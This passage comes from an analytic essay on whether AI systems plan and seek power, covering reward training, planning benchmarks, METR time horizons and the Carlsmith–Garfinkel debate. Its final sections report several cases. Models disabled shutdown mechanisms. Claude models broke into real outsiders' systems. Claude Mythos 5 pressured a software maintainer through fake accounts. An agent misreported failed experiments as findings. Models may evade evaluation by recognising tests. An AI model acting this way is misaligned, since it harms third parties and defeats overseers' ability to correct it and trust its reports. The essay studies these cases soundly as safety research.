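where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the attempts at that problem. Suppose a right answer earns one point and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so training makes every token in the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Nobody tells the model which steps were good.

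A block-stacking puzzle shows why this encourages planning. Block C is on top of block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An obvious start, moving C to the table and then A onto B, is a mistake because B still has to go on C and can't move with A on top of it. A model that writes down where the blocks would be after each move can detect the problem, go back, and put B on C before moving A. Attempts without this check more often end in an invalid plan and get no reward. Over many problems, training therefore makes checking and backtracking more common, as long as the model sometimes did them already.

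This training also avoids the difficulty that Bachmann and Nagarajan found with teacher forcing. Only one path in their puzzle leads to the goal. A model that can reason in writing before it answers can follow the path from 55 until it ends in the wrong place, then try 12, so it doesn't have to work backwards from the goal before it writes anything.

Reasoning like this is simulation-guided choice if the answer depends on it. The text alone doesn't show whether it does, because a model could write out checks that make no difference to its answer. Models also don't always need to write out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

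### More time with the same weights

AlphaGo without its search did not meet the thinking-time criterion, but a language model with a chain of thought can. Although the language model's weights are just as fixed, each pass can take account of what the model has already tried and rejected.

How much the extra time helps depends on whether the model can recognise a good answer. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 10 percent chance of working. After $k$ attempts, a model that can tell when a plan works will have found one with probability

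$$1 - 0.9^k$$

which is 65 percent for 10 attempts and 93 percent for 25. A model that can't tell has to pick one of its attempts at random, so its chance stays at 10 percent however long it works. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may learn from a mistake or keep repeating it. Still, the calculation shows why puzzles, mathematics and code suit written reasoning so well: checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

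Written reasoning probably now gives language models the dramatic improvement that Garfinkel had asked to see on problems with checkable answers, and Redwood Research's estimates support this. Someone can also raise the limit on reasoning tokens without any new training, so the worry about increasing a system's search applies to language models too.

### Planning that leaves something behind

A model given the same problem in a new conversation, without its earlier reasoning, has to start again, as a deployed AlphaGo does. To meet the lasting-improvement criterion, a system has to keep some of its results.

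The simplest way for an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps) to reuse a plan is to save notes in a file and read them later, as many agents can. Suppose an agent works for an hour on the best order for 30 deliveries, then saves the route and a note on which alternatives it ruled out. If it gets the same deliveries next week, it can start from that route and use the hour to improve it. When predicting what the agent will do, it makes sense to count the notes as part of the system, just as one would count a person's diary when predicting whether they will turn up to a meeting.

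Useful notes meet the criterion only if the improvement comes from the planning itself. If an agent tries to install a program, gets an error and writes down which version works, its notes don't qualify, because the agent has learned from new information. A fair test would give an agent the same problem twice with no new information in between, and compare its second attempt with and without the notes.

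Further training makes the improvement last longer. Developers can have a model solve problems at length, then train it on the solutions that pass a check. A model that once needed 20,000 tokens to find a method may then use that method straight away on similar problems. This is much like the cycle that trained AlphaGo Zero, with written reasoning in place of tree search. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. In each case, the model and its training procedure together can meet the lasting-improvement criterion. Between rounds of training, the model that people use doesn't meet it unless it also keeps notes.

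### Puzzles that models used to fail

Formal planning puzzles are a good test of written planning, because a program can check every plan and researchers can make the puzzles as hard as they like. For several years, language models did badly on them. PlanBench, a widely used set of such puzzles, has block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks, which an ideal planner can solve in 16 steps or fewer. Early models couldn't reliably solve even these, and they failed almost completely when researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Several studies concluded that language models can't plan.

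That conclusion is now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave seven models 360 new puzzles of eight types, based on a 2023 competition for specialised planning programs. Each puzzce was a formal description of the objects, the starting position, the goal, and what every action requires and changes. The models had no tools, such as a planning program, so they had to write out the whole plan themselves. The hardest block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks. The researchers also made a disguised version of every puzzle by replacing all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a planning program.

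| System | Puzzles solved (of 360) | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did much better than GPT-4.1 because OpenAI trained it to solve problems that require reasoning. This fits the account of reward training, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking for longer.

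When the names were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer puzzles and GPT-5 26 percent fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer. Gemini, the best model, therefore relied only slightly on meaningful names. It also wrote substantially more reasoning on the disguised puzzles, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have partly made up for the missing clues by thinking for longer.

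Recognising the disguised puzzles does not seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on them. Its reasoning text shows that it often saw through the disguise, for instance by working out that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban, and it could then have used strategies from its training. But it recognised only four of the eight types, and its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on those four and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised. If recognition had been keeping its score up, the score should have fallen less on the types it recognised.

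It is harder to tell how far ahead the models look. GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps in a puzzle about a lift taking passengers to their floors. A lift can carry its passengers one at a time, so even a very long plan may need hardly any search. In the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, which always works and avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what to move first.

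Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu also depends on two types of puzzle with very repetitive solutions. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would have won by 181 to 156. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of 45 puzzles and Gemini solved 15. So the models can produce plans that work, but they seem to be best where they can find a recipe and follow it carefully. People do this too, and finding the recipe may itself take planning. Models released since these tests may well do better.

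### What a long time horizon measures

A formal puzzle comes with complete rules, which real work doesn't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on more realistic tasks with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results on the same tasks. In a simple form, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

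$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is 50 percent, and this $h$ is the model's time horizon.

The 50 percent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

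Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The 27-hour figure is how long the task takes a person, and the model may not make plans covering that much time. METR explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would build it up gradually. If a model can write a program directly because it trained on many similar ones, a task that takes a person all afternoon may require little planning from the model.

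A better model also does not necessarily work for longer. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI systems use computers, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The thinking-time criterion compares the same model with more and less time, so these results do not show whether either model meets it.

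How long a task takes people is not a consistent guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. It rose much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between three minutes and 30, although both are tenfold increases in time.

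The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become about 12 hours or about 62.

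Success on long tasks is still some evidence of planning. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a long task, since many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. To do this, a model has to keep track of its work, but it may not have to look far ahead, because each error message helps show what to fix next. Tasks with permanent mistakes, or with no feedback until the end, would test planning better. Measuring one model's horizon under several limits on its reasoning would be another useful test.

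### Work with no answer to check

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The 2026 update includes some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

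Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra carried out a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

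A month later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

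Some of these failures have little to do with planning. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one, which is mostly a matter of taste. The models' reliance on first attempts is more relevant, because improving on a first attempt is what makes written reasoning so effective in mathematics. The models presumably could have revised their work, but a model that ranks its own draft above a better one has little reason to. More attempts wouldn't help it much either, just as they don't help a model that has to pick among its answers at random. Reward training also gives models the least practice at this kind of task, because no program can score a research plan.

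More computing doesn't necessarily make up for this. Owen and Bye describe a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved at most 15 percent of that method's gains. The same model may therefore meet the thinking-time criterion clearly when it solves an equation, but only weakly or not at all when it chooses a research project.

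### Planning that developers wanted

The history of written reasoning best supports the first of Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting AI systems to plan, which is that planning is useful. Developers wanted models to solve harder problems, so they trained them to reason at length, even though this made each answer cost more.

There is also some support for the idea that planners may be the most efficient systems to build. A language model uses far more computation to solve a formal puzzle than a specialised program, which often needs only seconds on a single processor. But someone must first write a formal description of the problem for the specialised program. A language model can start from an ordinary request, even an incomplete one, so using one general system for many jobs can be more efficient overall.

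Developers could reward right answers without specifying how a model should check its work or when it should backtrack. Those habits can emerge as by-products of training, as planning ahead for a rhyme did. But the developers chose problems that call for careful reasoning and gave the models room to do it, so calling the result an accident would be misleading.

Carlsmith's argument from usefulness, however, was mainly about new situations with little room for trial and error. Reward training has worked best in nearly opposite conditions, where a model can attempt thousands of problems and a program can mark every answer. Developers have shown that planning is useful enough to build, but most clearly on tasks unlike those he mainly had in mind.

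## Whether AI systems that plan seek power

Developers have built language models that plan, at least on tasks with answers that a program can check, but this doesn't settle whether those plans will include taking power. In his Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel said that his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was over the third of Carlsmith's six steps, that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy. Assuming that the first two steps hold, Carlsmith gave this a probability of 40 percent and Garfinkel 15 percent. If Garfinkel had used Carlsmith's figure for this step alone, his overall estimate would have risen from about 0.4 percent to about 1.1 percent.

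### Overlooking power or rejecting it

Carlsmith accepts that a planner with a bad objective might never consider seeking power. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they see, and this might also discourage the thinking that leads to it. He says it would be great news if planners that never consider seeking power turned out to be easy to train. But he expects training them to be a "delicate dance". The electrical grid system, for example, would have to search widely for ways to keep town A supplied without considering any plan to lock out the operators.

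Garfinkel compared such a system to people, who rarely consider murder, but he mainly suggested that a system might well consider harmful ways of gaining power and consistently rate them very badly, almost regardless of what else they would achieve. It would then consider them less and less, because a planner has little reason to keep considering options it always rejects. Such a system doesn't have to overlook anything, so the objection about the delicate dance mostly doesn't apply to it.

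He illustrates this with a system that learns from human feedback. Its trainers penalise violence and anything close to it. They also penalise walking through fire exits, but the training building has only one. The system learns to avoid that door, not fire exits in general. In a new building, it sometimes walks through fire exits but still never hurts anyone. Its objectives are wrong, but not in a way that gives it a reason to seek power.

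Carlsmith found the example useful and tentatively suggested that objectives to bring about outcomes are more closely connected to power-seeking than objectives that rule out certain kinds of action. The fire-exit system is missing a rule, whereas the grid system's objective is the wrong outcome, which more control would help it achieve. How worrying a flawed objective is therefore depends a lot on which of these flaws training tends to produce.

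Garfinkel also finds human history fairly reassuring. Violence sometimes helped our ancestors and sometimes got them killed or expelled from their group. Even this mixed feedback left many people treating some violent acts as nearly off-limits. Developers would almost never reward an AI system for killing someone, and they could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off.

Carlsmith replied that this might work and is one of his main sources of optimism, but he sees two difficulties. A system that has learned not to kill people might find something that doesn't quite count as killing, such as freezing them. People also want AI systems to seek some kinds of power, such as useful new information, so developers can't simply train them to avoid everything that looks like power-seeking. The first difficulty probably gets worse as systems become better planners, because they will search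 more widely and find more actions that only just avoid a prohibition.

Planning matters to Garfinkel's optimism in another way. He imagines a toy car that can keep its engine off or turn it on and drive at various speeds. Turning on the engine helps achieve nearly every possible goal about where the car ends up. But if people penalise the car whenever it does so, it will soon learn not to, and adding a thousand more speeds wouldn't make this harder to learn. He thinks something similar holds for more complicated systems that learn only from feedback. Before a helpful assistant could learn to conquer the world, it would have to go through a stage of trying incompetently, and people would notice.

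He was less confident about systems that plan, because a planner could improve its strategy in an internal simulation that nobody can read. Carlsmith agreed that planning makes an important difference. A system could learn how to plan by trial and error, then plan something that training had never rewarded. He is more worried that trainers will reward good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning, as they would with a schemer, than that they will reward obviously terrible behaviour.

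### Being able to plan and acting on a plan

Carlsmith later divided the conditions for power-seeking more finely in a 2024 post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He separates being able to plan from behaving a certain way because of a plan. Similarly, he had earlier declined to count merely writing out a business plan as planning. People can plan, but they often act without planning. Leela's network sometimes finds a winning move and plays another, which shows that even a system that has looked ahead may not act on the result.

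To seek power, a system that acts on its plans must also stick to them long enough to carry them out, and its search must include a plan for taking power. Carlsmith describes two ways the search might leave this out. The system might be like most employees, who have never considered embezzling from their company and would immediately reject the idea if they did. Or it might be like a sociopath who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour, but might do it as soon as the idea came up.

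Carlsmith thinks it would be more worrying to rely on a system overlooking things as the sociopath does, because people's safety would depend on a very capable system continuing to make a mistake by its own standards. This helps to explain why he and Garfinkel disagreed. The delicate dance is a problem for developers who need a system like the unimaginative sociopath, but Garfinkel was hoping for one more like the honest employee.

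Even a system that considers taking power has to prefer it to the alternatives. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. In simplified form, she will try it if

$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

where $p$ is her chance of success, $A$ is how much she values the money in those circumstances, $I$ is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved, $F$ is how bad it would be to fail, and $S$ is how satisfied she is with her present life. (Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI system would calculate this exactly.)

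Suppose that $A$ is 60, $I$ is 20, $F$ is 80 and $S$ is 10. With an even chance of success, the left side is −20, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 99 percent, the left side becomes 38.8 and she steals the money, although her character hasn't changed. But if she disliked lying and stealing much more, so that $I$ was 55, the left side would be only about 4 with a 99 percent chance of success, and she would stay honest.

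So the usefulness of power isn't enough to make a system seek it. Carlsmith says that arguments about AI risk have tended to neglect the other terms, as his own 2021 report somewhat did. In his view, the classic arguments work best for a system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system would face little risk of failure, and it could probably find a route that its inhibitions didn't block. The case is much less clear for weaker systems. For example, someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip wouldn't leave home for a month to conquer the world just to be more certain the paperclip exists.

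The same reasoning limits what we can learn from a system's good behaviour. A system might refrain from seeking power because it dislikes what it would have to do or because it expects to fail, and we can't tell which from its behaviour until it is likely to succeed.

In early 2025, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents could already make plans, act on them, stick to them and aim at outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to say whether they considered taking power, or whether they cared about outcomes far enough in the future for power to help bring them about.

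### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models use their full abilities to achieve a goal. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

where $R$ is how well the model does on average, $R_0$ is how well it would do by acting at random, and $R^*$ is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. For example, suppose that the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If choosing at random gives 15 cm, the model is capable of 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does its best.

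The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 percent. The researchers assessed each model's capability by first giving it the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interruptions. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks.

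Most of the models did not use their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short.

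How hard a model tried seems a fairly stable trait, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher were also more willing to rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell.

These results are good evidence that models don't always use the abilities they have. A model that doesn't measure a block twice to get its tower right also seems unlikely to seize resources to do so. But the researchers ran the tests in early 2025, partly on models from 2024, and they left out reasoning models because those kept making up the results of their own actions. Developers have since trained models to keep working on long tasks, so current ones may well use much more of their ability.

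The tests also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model may have stopped measuring because it was trained to keep its answers short, in which case it was pursuing a different goal fairly well. A low score also isn't always a fault. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require people not to pursue a goal by every available means. Their measure can't distinguish such restraint from laziness, though looking inside the model might help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes combining behavioural tests with probes for information about the goal, before and after an agent reasons.

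### Whether mistakes serve a goal

A system that is pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by giving them the same tasks many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error on a multiple-choice question is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if it picks a different answer each time. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that is always wrong in the same way and 1 for a model whose errors are completely inconsistent.

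Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became.

Part of the explanation is that harder questions take longer, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

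Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results count against the idea that the models they tested usually fail because of a stable hidden goal. Errors became more consistent when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, so it would be wrong to infer that thinking for longer makes models erratic. An unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model has got lost.

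The tasks are also a poor test of the risk argument because they have correct answers, and a model that gets a chemistry question wrong probably isn't pursuing a different goal. Models that are inconsistent when they don't know what to do may still be quite consistent when they do.

A more serious problem is that the measure treats rare disasters as noise. Suppose a system tries to seize power in one run out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the rest. Each run is scored 1 if the system tries to seize power and 0 if it doesn't, and the right answer is 0. The average squared error is then 0.01, of which 0.0099 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 99 percent. By this measure the system would look like a hot mess, but the one bad run could still involve a careful and competent plan.

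### Models that prevented their own shutdown

More direct evidence would come from models that try to gain or keep power. In each apparent case, it matters whether the model sought power as a means to something else, whether it formed a plan to get it, and whether its aim went beyond its assigned task.

Staying switched on is a simple form of power, because a system that is off can't achieve anything. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of easy problems on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. The group's paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reports that this happened in up to 97 percent of runs, and that several models sometimes did it despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

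Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they may have prioritized the wrong one. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

Ambiguity probably explains a lot of the behaviour, but the result is still relevant. A model that prevents a shutdown to finish its work is keeping power as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. At least in Gemini's case, though, the motive was weak enough for one sentence of clearer instruction to override it. Palisade Research also found that models resisted more when the wording mentioned self-preservation, which is harder to explain by confusion about priorities. The models might have been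 protecting themselves or imitating the many stories in which computers do so.

The models probably did some planning, since they had to infer that a shutdown would stop them from finishing. But the plan was very short, and there is little sign that staying on served any goal beyond solving a few more problems. Carlsmith's condition that a system's goals extend far enough into the future was therefore barely met, if at all.

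### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The models were told they were in a simulation, but the tests had been set up wrongly and were connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

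Anthropic judged this behaviour to be misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions in these four cases.

The models were told to break into computers in the tests, so we don't need instrumental convergence to explain why they did it, even though access to other people's computers is a kind of power and they used it as a means. They very likely planned some of the steps, since a break-in usually takes several that depend on each other. As far as Anthropic's account shows, they were still trying to complete the exercise. The fault was how easily they kept believing that nobody real was involved.

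These incidents don't fit the picture of a hot mess very well either. The models' actions served the goal they had been assigned, but the models misjudged where to stop.

In a more troubling case in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In its own assessment in October 2026, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

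This comes closer to the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument, because the model was trying to gain influence over a person who stood in its way. Inventing several people to support one request is also hard to explain as a single bad habit. It looks like a plan that anticipated the maintainer's reaction, which requires a little strategic awareness. Again, the known facts don't suggest that the model wanted influence over anyone after the exercise ended, so a lasting hidden goal is an unlikely explanation, though its absence would not have made the episode much better for the maintainer.

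*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes what happened when the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This counts against the most optimistic version of Garfinkel's view. He hoped that training would make systems rate harmful ways of gaining power very badly while they were planning. Here, a model could recognise the harm when asked about it, but that didn't reliably stop it from taking the harmful option. Carlsmith's distinction between an ability and what drives behaviour therefore applies to moral judgement as well as to planning. However, the model was tested on a hacking task without its normal safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of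 how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. But their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The improvement may come partly from a stronger tendency to avoid the attack and partly from detecting the test. Only the stronger tendency would still protect people when a model treated the situation as real.
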